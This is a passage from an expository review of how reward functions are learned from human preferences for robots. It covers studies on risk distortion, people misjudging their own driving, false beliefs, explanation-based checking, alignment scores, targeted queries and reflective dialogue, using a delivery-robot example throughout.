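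So a sizeable minority of people may have no ranking, fixed or varying, of options designed to be hard to compare. The other people's choices are consistent with having one. In Regenwetter's replication, every participant's choices also fitted well with the condition that majority choices never form a cycle, as one would expect if each participant had a single ranking and made some random mistakes. But for four of them, a model that predicts such cycles also fitted well.

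### Rare collisions

A robot that drives through a crowded lobby usually arrives without trouble but occasionally hits somebody. Under a reward function, the score for such a route is the sum of each possible outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. But behavioural economists have found that people tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants, and that losses tend to affect them more than equal gains.

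Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied what this does to software that learns rewards from preferences. They model the distortion of probability as

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ),

where p is the true probability and w(p) is the weight the person gives it. When γ is 1, the two are equal. When γ is 0.5, as in the stronger of the two risk profiles that Tung and colleagues use, a 1% chance counts as about 11.7% and a 50% chance as about 43.5%.

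Suppose a tester's penalty is 1 for each tile and 100 for a collision. They compare a route that carries some risk of collision with a longer but completely safe one. Leaving out the rest of the theory, this is how they would choose and what the software would infer if it assumed that they used the true probabilities:

| Chance of a collision | Longest detour by expected reward | Longest detour this tester accepts | Collision penalty the software infers |
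|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 tile | 11.7 tiles | 1,170 |
| 50% | 50 tiles | 43.5 tiles | 87 |

No single penalty explains both choices, so the software will fit a compromise that is wrong for both. Asking more questions of the same kind won't help. The choices also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

Tung and colleagues tested the effect in a two-dimensional simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. At each decision, the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The software simulated each action 50 times to estimate the range of outcomes. It scored each outcome on the robot's progress, smoothness, collisions and clearance from pedestrians, and on how far pedestrians had to step aside. Some simulated users then chose actions by expected reward, while others distorted the probabilities and reacted more strongly to losses.

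Software that assumed users choose by expected reward did best with users who did so. With risk-sensitive users, it kept making poor choices even as it received more answers, while software that estimated both the reward and how risk sensitivity distorted the answers improved steadily.

The users were all programs, so the simulation can't show how many human testers would distort the risk of a collision, or by how much. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave experiments with people for later. One of their risk profiles uses values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people in general, not for people judging robots. The simulation also can't represent very rare events, because an outcome that happens once in 50 runs already has an estimated probability of 2%.

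The distortion is just a measurement problem if the tester, on being told that they are treating a 1% risk like a 12% risk, would agree that this is a mistake. In that case they have an ordinary reward function with a collision penalty of 100, and the software should correct for the distortion. But if they understand the figures and still want the 11-tile detour, no reward function of the usual kind represents what they want.

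This distortion changes with the probability, unlike an overreaction that doubles every puddle's penalty. Questions about several levels of risk can therefore separate the distortion from the penalty, provided the software assumes the right shape for the curve. Standard preference queries don't vary the risk. As Tung and colleagues point out, they usually show trajectories with a fixed outcome, so the tester sees the robot either hit somebody or not. A robot that hits somebody on one trip in a thousand would look safe in almost every recording.

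### Recognizing one's own driving

A tester might try to avoid these questions by showing the software how they would do the task. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car to drive as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated car for 15 to 20 minutes through situations such as changing lanes behind a slow car and turning at traffic lights. On a later day, they rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

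The participants didn't know that one of the cars drove like them. The researchers changed the scenery, reordered the situations and smoothed some of the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognized their own struggles with the simulator's controls. They measured how defensive each driving style was using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections.

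Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one situation. But they tended to think the style they preferred was theirs. In each situation, between 80% and 93% most preferred the style they considered closest to their own, and the correlation between the defensiveness of the two was 0.86. The correlation between the style they believed was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40.

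Depending on the situation, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their own style. They still did better than chance, since picking one of the four cars at random would be wrong 75% of the time. Their mistakes went in both directions. When a slow car forced a lane change, several participants drove more defensively than the defensive car. One of them later watched their own driving and said it left more room than they would have. In that situation, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, partly because few of the available cars were as cautious as they were.

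These results count against methods that infer a tester's reward function from the tester's behaviour or their own account of it. Suppose a tester follows the car in front at a distance of 1.2 seconds, believes the distance is 2 seconds, and feels comfortable as a passenger at 2 seconds. Software that builds the test from the tester's driving will fail the car they would like. Software that asks how they drive will get the distance they prefer, but only because their mistaken belief happens to match their preference.

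The study doesn't show that people misjudge what they want as passengers, because their ratings may have reflected that well and their own driving may have reflected what they wanted as drivers. Basu and colleagues note that earlier research found people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. A reward function with control as one of its features could therefore fit both participants' driving and their preferences as passengers. How participants wanted the car's driving to differ from their own also varied significantly between situations. A reward function can accommodate this too, but only if it includes the features of the situation that matter to them.

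The study's size and method allow other explanations. Participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have liked a car first and then assumed that it drove like them. They could choose only from the four styles offered, and they couldn't feel the car move in the simulator, which may have affected how fast it seemed.

Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *What driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars* describes a larger survey, in which researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their driving and concluded that passengers generally want a less aggressive version of a human driver. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, apparently about the same survey, reports that people who trusted AI and self-driving cars were the exception and wanted a car that matched their own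 driving. The other respondents seem to have wanted something different from how they believed they drove, whereas Basu's participants preferred what they believed was their own style. Respondents described driving in words, so the researchers couldn't compare how either group believed they drove with how they actually drove.

People's descriptions of their decisions are unreliable in other areas too. Gombolay (2024), in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, reviews evidence that what people say they are doing while solving a problem differs from what they do, and that experts may not think in rules they could put into words. A tester's explanation of a choice is therefore weak evidence of the reward function behind it, even when the choice is sound.

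### False beliefs that look like values

People judge a robot's behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next, and those expectations can be wrong. Suppose two testers both prefer that the delivery robot take the long route around the wet tile. The first dislikes the trail the robot would leave on the floor and counts this as a loss of 10. The second doesn't mind wet floors but believes the water has a 10% chance of breaking the robot, which would be a loss of 100. This belief is false because the robot is waterproof, but it also gives an expected loss of 10, so both testers score the short route at −14 and the long one at −8.

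| Tester | Reason for avoiding the puddle | Preferred route now | Preferred route after learning that the robot is waterproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A different value: dislikes wet trails | Long | Long |
| Second | A false belief: expects a breakdown | Long | Short |

Software that infers penalties only from the testers' choices will assign both a wet-tile penalty of about 10. The second tester's true penalty is 0, so the resulting test will wrongly fail a robot that drives safely through the puddle. This tester may know their own reward function perfectly well and, if asked, could correctly write down 100 for a breakdown and 0 for water.

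To tell a false belief from a different value, researchers can change the belief and see whether the preference changes. Shaheen, West and Zhang did this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, a randomized experiment with 211 people, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University. All participants had the same goal, which was to help plan a route for Elfie the Elf across a grid of tiles to a cookie without falling into holes.

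Some participants saw a grassy landscape and others an icy one. The researchers then told them at random either that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, or that the ground was slippery and Elfie could fall if she walked beside a hole. On stable ground the best plan was usually to take a short route along the edges, and on slippery ground it was to keep away from them. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip, then gave feedback in three games:

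- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they stopped the plan by placing obstacles, and Elfie had to find another way from there.

The participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from watching her slip or arrive safely. The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground.

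The instructions changed both what people believed and the feedback they gave. Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on feedback came through participants' beliefs about slipping. The figures below measure how far the "stable" message moved people towards the edge-hugging routes, in standard deviations of the feedback score.

| Landscape | Effect through the rated belief | Remaining effect | Share through the rated belief |
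|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 | 0.48 | 56% |
| Ice | 0.33 | 0.66 | 33% |

The effect through belief was statistically significant in both landscapes and did not differ significantly between them. The researchers also found no evidence that it differed between the three games. Switching from comparisons to corrections or an off-switch would therefore not protect a tester from their own false beliefs.

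The remaining effect is harder to interpret. A single rating on a five-point scale may have missed part of what people believed, or some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. To make the second less likely, the instructions described the ground without telling people which route to choose. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the shares in the table also depend on how well the analysis accounted for other differences between people, such as how cautious they were. The analysis did include measures of each person's beliefs and behaviour before the instructions.

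The total effect doesn't depend on that analysis. People with the same stated goal gave different feedback because the researchers had told them different things about the ground. This is evidence against the way software usually measures a reward, which treats every choice as if the person understood the world correctly, but not against the existence of the reward or people's access to it. The researchers used a simple game and told people that the ground was either safe or dangerous, so the study can't show how large the effect would be for subtler misconceptions about a real robot.

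Beliefs about the robot itself can have a similar effect. Shaheen and colleagues discuss work by Dandekar and colleagues, who found that people's preferences between behaviours depend on what they believe the agent can do. A tester who doubts that a robot can turn in a narrow corridor might reject a route the robot could easily follow.

Letting the tester watch the robot would correct some of these beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that a cautious person might never allow the robot to try the action that would prove them wrong. The second tester in the example could keep sending the robot around the puddle for years. With each trip it recorded, software would assign a higher probability to the tester disliking water.

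### Changing strategy while working with a robot

People also adjust to the robots they work with. In 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah proposed cross-training, a method in which a person and a robot adapt to each other as they learn a shared task. In later experiments on mutual adaptation, Nikolaidis and other colleagues studied people who changed their strategy while working with a robot. If a tester's choices change like this, their reward function may have changed, or they may only be tolerating the robot's behaviour.

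Suppose a person and a robot load a trolley together. The person values loading the heaviest boxes first at 10 and sorting the boxes by floor at 8. If the two follow different plans, they get in each other's way and the result is worth 0. The robot keeps sorting by floor, so the person gives in and gets 8 rather than insisting and getting 0. The person's strategy has changed, but they value all three outcomes the same as before.

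They might also have learned something. Perhaps they assumed that sorting by floor would be slow and then saw that it wasn't. Or they might have come to like a tidy trolley for its own sake. An observer who only counts how many people switched can't tell these explanations apart, but two further checks could:

| Why the person switched | Given a robot that follows their lead | Shown that sorting by floor is actually slower |
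|---|---|---|
| They complied | Go back to heaviest first | Still want heaviest first |
| They learned that sorting seemed just as fast | Keep sorting by floor | Go back to heaviest first |
| They came to value a tidy trolley | Keep sorting by floor | Keep sorting by floor, if tidiness matters enough to them |

If people are only complying with a stubborn robot, their choices reflect what they want given that robot, not what they would want if they could choose the robot. That would be a problem only for measuring their reward function. Learning new facts does not change the reward function either, though the person may now reject some of the answers they gave in an old test. Only a change in what they value would count against the claim that a tester has a single, fixed reward function, and somebody would then have to decide which version to use.

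Preference queries avoid some of the pressure to comply. A tester who watches two recordings can choose freely, since neither robot will get in their way afterwards. But somebody who has worked with one robot for months may choose the familiar behaviour because any other would disrupt their routine. That disruption has little to do with how good the other behaviour would be once they were used to it.

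People's choices can change even when they have not seen the robot act. On the icy maps, Shaheen and colleagues found that people chose slightly safer routes in the first game than in the third, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, although they had received no new information and had never seen Elfie move. On the grassy maps there was no significant change. Fatigue or practice could explain such a small shift, so it does not show that people's attitude to falling into holes had changed.

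People's teaching skill and confidence also change. Gombolay cites evidence that people can get worse at teaching a robot when their only information is its attempts at the task, and that they judge their own teaching ability partly by what they believe the robot thinks of them. A person who loses confidence may start accepting behaviour they would previously have corrected. Their later answers would make their standards look lower, even if what they wanted had not changed.

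Longer studies can detect changes in preference only if the researchers keep each session's results separate. Tversky's experiment lasted five weeks, but he reported each student's choices as totals over all the sessions. The student with the clearest cycle chose gamble a over gamble d in 9 of 20 trials. The student could have produced that total by wavering every week or by preferring a at the start and d by the end.

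A study of people living with a delivery robot could repeat the same preference queries every month, along with questions about what they expect the robot to do. It would also need a comparison group without a robot, to show how much answers change for ordinary reasons. If the wet-tile penalty fell from 6 to 3 only among the robot's users, and their beliefs about water damage hadn't changed, that would be reasonable evidence that living with the robot had changed what they wanted. If the penalty fell in both groups, the robot would probably not be the cause, but a test written in the first month would be just as out of date.

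## Trials of methods that ask less of the tester

A tester who can't write down a reward function, and whose choices don't always reflect one, may still be able to notice that a robot avoids a puddle for the wrong reason, or explain what they disliked about a trip they have just watched. Researchers have tried four kinds of method that rely on easier tasks like these. Most are for correcting a robot while it learns, but a tester could use the same answers to build a test.

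### Rejecting a robot's reasons

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduced REVEALE, a method in which the robot explains its reward and a tester accepts or rejects the explanation. In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns from pairs of recorded trips, one better and one worse. In the better trips, the driver always stops for a person walking dogs, and no dog appears alone.

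Several reward functions fit these recordings. One rewards stopping only for people, another rewards stopping for dogs only when a person is with them, and another rewards stopping for either people or dogs. The tester wants the car to stop for either, but the car may have learned to stop for dogs only when a person is with them. Watching the car in the recorded situations wouldn't reveal this, because it stops correctly in all of them.

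REVEALE works as follows.

1. The tester picks a situation from the recordings, such as a person walking two dogs, and asks the car to explain its reward there.
2. The car displays the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation.
4. After a rejection, the car displays the explanation that another possible reward function would give, and the tester picks the better of the two.
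5. The software rules out reward functions that don't fit the tester's answers, chooses the most probable one left, and repeats the process until a function passes every test.

A follow-up a year later, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives the numbers for the car's explanation shown in the first column below. The second column has invented numbers for a car that stops for either a person or a dog.

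| Feature | Car that needs a person to be there | Car that stops for either |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Person and dogs together | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Other objects | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Half of the first car's explanation depends on the person and the dogs appearing together. A tester can infer from this that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even without having seen it encounter one. The tester only has to recognize that a dog should matter on its own, without supplying any weights or having thought of stray dogs beforehand.

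REVEALE is better at exposing a robot that relies on the wrong feature than one that gives the right feature the wrong weight. Suppose every wet tile in a delivery robot's training had a yellow warning sign beside it, and the robot learned to avoid signs. Its explanation would show that it was avoiding the sign, and almost any tester would reject that. But if a robot has weights of −1 for a tile and a further −6 for a wet one, its explanation would correctly show water as the main reason, with 86% of the penalty on a wet tile. In the wet-tile building, a tester whose own penalty for water is 10 needs a robot whose penalty for water is above 8, which means a share above 89%, and few people could tell that 86% was too low.

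Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single answer can be enough if the tester supplies the exact explanation that the right reward function would give. But for a linear function, one of their kinds of explanation is the list of weights, so a tester who could supply it could already write the function down. Asking the tester to choose between explanations is more realistic. If the explanations are random, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so removing 99% of them takes about seven choices. Mahmud and colleagues say this assumption may not hold in practice.

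It also assumes that the tester never makes a mistake. With a linear reward function, the software assigns zero probability to any function that contradicts an answer, so one wrong choice can permanently rule out the function the tester wants.

The testers in the experiments were simulated. Mahmud and colleagues ran REVEALE in five small simulated worlds, with 60 random variations, and measured success against reward functions they had written. In the world with dogs, a car that learned from 128 ranked pairs of trips did much better after 64 further choices between explanations, but only if the explanations showed whether each feature counted for or against stopping.

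| What the car learned from | Average reward | Worst reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked trips alone | −4.19 | −6.8 |
| Ranked trips and explanations with plus and minus signs | −2.01 | −2.1 |
| Ranked trips and explanations without signs | −15.6 | −23.0 |
| The true reward function, for comparison | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Explanations without signs were worse than no explanations. The car learned from these explanations that dogs were important, but not whether to stop for them. Even in the versions with signs, the car met a dangerous situation about 11% of the time. Adding more ranked trips from the same source didn't help, because those trips had no stray dogs either.

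In the follow-up, Mahmud and colleagues replace the tester with a "critic", a person or program that judges both the robot's behaviour and its explanations. They describe checking explanations as simple and effective for non-experts, but their evidence comes from the same simulations. In Sanneman and Shah's experiments, people understood reward functions less well as the number of features grew, which is a reason to check the claim about non-experts with real testers. Mahmud and colleagues plan to try explanations in ordinary language and to work out guarantees that allow for a critic who makes mistakes.

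### Scoring a reward function against a ranking

A tester who would struggle to judge an explanation might still be able to put a few trips in order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for projects in which one person knows the task and another writes the reward function. The person who knows the task ranks some behaviours. Software ranks the same behaviours by the proposed reward function, then compares the two rankings one pair at a time:

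score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

The paper's example is a car that can arrive safely (worth 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). It can also take a risky trip, which ends in a crash 10% of the time and is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. From best to worst, the reward function ranks the options as arriving safely, taking the risky trip, staying parked and crashing. Suppose the tester would rather stay parked than take the risky trip but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

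| Arriving, parked, crashing | Value of the risky trip | Score | Best option by this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, −50 | 4 | 0.67 | Arriving safely |
| 10, 0, −100 | −1 | 1 | Arriving safely |
| −1, 0, −50 | −5.9 | 0.67 | Staying parked |

The first and last functions get the same score, but a car using the last one would never leave its parking space. The score weights every disagreement equally, including one about which option is best. This makes it useful for comparing drafts of a reward function, whereas Brown and colleagues' test checks whether the robot's best behaviour is right.

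The score allows for some gaps in a tester's preferences. If the tester considers parking and the risky trip equally good, the first function scores 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. If the tester can't compare the two, they can leave that pair out, and the function scores 1.

But the method assumes that a person's rankings are transitive. If a tester's answers about three options form a cycle, no reward function that ranks the options without ties can score above 0.33. Someone looking only at the score might think the reward function was bad and keep adjusting it.

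In the paper's study, 11 practitioners chose reward functions for Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty game. Their success rate in choosing functions that trained good agents rose by 41% when they saw the score.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights to teach a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of landings and saw which landing in each pair a domain expert preferred. All 11 saw the total reward their weights gave each landing, and six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted how often the agents landed on the pad.

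| | With the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average success rate in landing | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the workload was 30% lower with the score, but the groups were tiny. Without the score, the average success rate was 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that error describes differences between the five participants, one person's weights must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never.

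The domain expert was one of the researchers, so the practitioners were fitting weights to somebody else's ranking, much as participants in the writing experiments had translated somebody else's task. The study supports using the score to help write a reward function, but it doesn't test whether the expert's ranking reflected what the expert wanted.

Because 44 adjustments is still a lot of work, the researchers also wrote software that learns the reward function directly by maximizing a smooth version of the score. They prove that, in an idealized limit, wrong answers don't change which reward functions are best if some function fits all the correct answers and every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. This result applies to a tester who is sometimes careless, but not to one who consistently overreacts to puddles.

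### Asking for another demonstration

Both REVEALE and the alignment score start from behaviours that somebody has already ranked. A person can also teach a robot by moving its arm through the task, but may not attend equally to every part of it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on the cup.

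The software models this with two numbers for each feature: θ, how much the feature matters to the person, and β, how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where φ₁(τ), φ₂(τ) and so on are the features of the demonstration. Only the product βθ affects behaviour. If it is near zero for the laptop, the demonstrations can't show whether θ or β is small. This is a limited version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, where the same behaviour fits different combinations of values and habits.

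Merker and colleagues direct the person's attention to features they may have neglected. The software calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the teacher did or didn't attend to that feature. If the distance to the laptop varies so widely that the person may not have been attending to it, the robot tells them it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. If the person now attends to the laptop, a large β is a reasonable assumption, and the new demonstrations should contain information about θ.

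A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, to avoid asking about every object on the table. This saves time but favours people with typical values. Someone who minds the robot passing over their lunch might never be asked about the food.

In May 2026, Merker and colleagues reported a study in which 12 people taught a real Franka robot arm to carry a mug. Each person taught it in three conditions:

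- Unguided: the robot asked for demonstrations and gave no other information.
- Rollout: the robot first carried the mug as it had learned to, then asked for demonstrations.
- Explanation: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, then asked for demonstrations.

The feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from a laptop in another. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed earlier set and measured the change in normalized reward, which puts a robot's performance on a common scale.

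| Condition | Change in normalized reward | Workload from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Explanations did significantly better than either alternative, though the gain was only about 2% of the scale. Workload did not differ significantly. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

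Much of the gain came from how the software used the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, the software could assume that the person was focusing on the laptop and give that feature more weight. Without this weighting, the change in the explanation condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

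The explanations did change what people tried to teach. Participants who heard an explanation usually said they had emphasized the feature it named, while those who watched the robot often misidentified its problem. This is more evidence that people struggle to infer a fault in a reward function from behaviour.

Participants still gave different demonstrations when the robot named a feature. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and others moved the mug as far away as they could. In the task about distance from a person, the standard deviation of participants' average distance scores rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with an explanation. Participants also became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't mentioned, so their demonstrations may have shown the named feature in isolation rather than how they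 would balance it against the others.

### Asking for a choice about one feature

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with preference queries, which require no physical effort. The software first divides the features into three groups. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about features the person taught well, discards what they seemed to show about unsettled features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of trajectories for which the person's preference should be most informative. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unsettled features, the two trajectories usually differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

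In simulations, the new starting point improved performance over standard preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with a stove.

Twelve people then answered questions about simulated trajectories of a robot carrying coffee. Each person tried all four combinations of the old or new starting point, with or without an explanation, and answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward function, and they helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload score from about 25 to about 17 out of 100, but they didn't make people feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn. People's rankings of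 the four combinations didn't differ significantly.

A question about one named feature leaves out the trade-offs that a test may depend on. Suppose the delivery robot's tester is comparing the short wet route with the long dry one and is told, "Please focus on water." Testers with wet-tile penalties of 3 and 30 will both choose the dry route. Without the instruction, the tester with a penalty of 3 would have chosen the short route, because the boundary is at 4. The instruction makes the question easier, but it removes the comparison between water and distance that the test needs.

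Merker and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation. When only one feature was unsettled, questions with explanations helped quickly at first, but performance then declined as answers accumulated. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Some human participants noticed this too. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.

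Both studies gave participants four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop, and away from people. In the October study, participants also watched three trajectories that were good according to the experimenters' reward function. A participant who didn't mind carrying coffee over their own laptop would have had to set that preference aside, or the researchers would have counted them as a poor teacher.

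Participants didn't supply the original teaching in either study, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The results therefore support asking about a feature once it has been identified as unsettled. They don't show that the software can identify which features real people's teaching has left unsettled, or distinguish a feature someone overlooked from one they don't care about.

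### Working out preferences in conversation

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2025), Blair, Larson and Law draw on psychological research to argue that people in unfamiliar situations seldom have ready-made preferences and instead construct them by thinking. Their system therefore tries to help people decide what they want as well as say it.

1. The person names a value, such as respect, and watches a varied selection of behaviours.
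2. They explain in their own words why each behaviour does or doesn't show that value.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they could consider.
4. The person says whether those features matter and why. If this changes their view, they go through the examples again.
5. The language model finds the behaviour it is least sure how to classify, and the person explains their judgment of that one too.

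A language model reads the whole conversation and classifies each new behaviour as showing the value or not, rather than producing a list of weights. If it gives "respectful" a probability of 55% and "disrespectful" 45%, it is very uncertain, and that behaviour would be a good one to ask about.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent that picked apples in a shared orchard was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm somebody. After a reflective dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the system on 20 that it hadn't seen. They compared it with a version that had the person's comments on the same kinds of example but no dialogue.

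| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it | Neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving car, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 79% |

(The orchard figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50%.)

The gain from dialogue was clear in the orchard (p = 0.002) and less certain for the car, where the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 27 percentage points. Dialogue also needed only four examples per person in the orchard and six for the car. But with 30 labels, a simple neural network did much better than dialogue on the car's dilemmas. A tester willing to label 30 scenarios might do better without dialogue, at least in some domains.

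An accuracy of 68% is also too low for an answer key. With ten questions and independent errors, the whole key would be right only about 2% of the time.

### Whether the conversation finds a preference or creates one

Several orchard participants said in interviews that their idea of respect had changed. Many began with simple rules, such as staying in one's own part of the orchard, and added conditions as they saw more examples. Five reconsidered their definitions after the system suggested other features, but at least one kept the same view throughout.

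Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection helps people refine their values. The suggestions may also have changed what people valued. Participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so their labels would reflect any such change, but the version without dialogue had no record of the parts of the conversation that might have caused it. Its lower accuracy could mean that people expressed their existing values less fully without dialogue, or that the dialogue gave them new ones.

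There is some evidence that people were expressing values they already had. Only seven of the 21 orchard participants and one of the nine people in the car study went back through the examples after the system's suggestions. The average gain in the car study was still 12 percentage points, so changes of mind probably don't explain all of it. But the sample was small, and people may have changed their views without going back.

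Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing the suggestions at random. Suppose each tester of a delivery robot has a wet-tile penalty somewhere between 3 and 6. The system asks some testers to think about the person who mops the floor and others to think about people waiting for late parcels. If testers end up near the same penalty whichever suggestion they hear, the conversation is probably helping them find a preference they already had. If the first group settles near 6 and the second near 3, the suggestion is determining the penalty. Labels collected before the conversation and a month later would show whether the preference was new and whether it lasted.

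A preference that somebody forms in conversation may be a reasonable basis for a test, because they may have considered it more carefully than the one they started with. In Wang's terms, they may have resolved a hard choice by deliberating. But whoever chooses the suggestions has some control over which robots pass, and a company could suggest considerations that favour its own robot.

### What the methods require and how researchers scored them

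A tester could use any of these methods on the delivery robot, but each would ask for a different kind of judgment.

| Method | What it might ask | Ability it requires | Standard for success | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEALE | Is a warning sign a good reason to avoid this tile? | Recognizing a bad reason | The experimenters' reward function | Simulated testers |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Can you put these trips in order? | Ranking behaviours | The experimenters' task | Two groups of 11 practitioners |
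| Targeted questions | Which trip handles the water better? | Answering about a named feature | The experimenters' reward function | Two groups of 12 people |
| Reflective dialogue | Why did you dislike that trip, and does the cleaner matter? | Reflecting and explaining | The participants' own labels | Groups of 21 and 9 people |

Only Blair and colleagues used a standard that came from the participants. This makes their study the most relevant to testers' knowledge of their own values, but its scores are harder to interpret. They don't report asking anyone to label the same scenarios twice. If people changed a fifth of their labels from one day to the next, no system could be expected to match a new set of labels much more than 80% of the time. Some of the gap between 68% and 100% may therefore come from inconsistency in the participants' labels rather than from the system.

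The methods also differ in who decides which features count. The experiments with REVEALE, the alignment score and targeted questions all used features the researchers had listed in advance. In the orchard conversations, participants used 12 different features to judge respect. One person used a single feature, three people used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A tester whose objection wasn't on the researchers' list couldn't express it by ranking trips or answering questions about a named feature.

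Using the methods one after another might help. A conversation could bring out the features that matter to a tester, who could then rank trips that differ in several of those features to narrow down the weights. If a range of acceptable weights remained, the tester could check the robot against the whole range. None of these studies tried such a combination, and it would still depend on the tester's rankings staying the same after the conversation.
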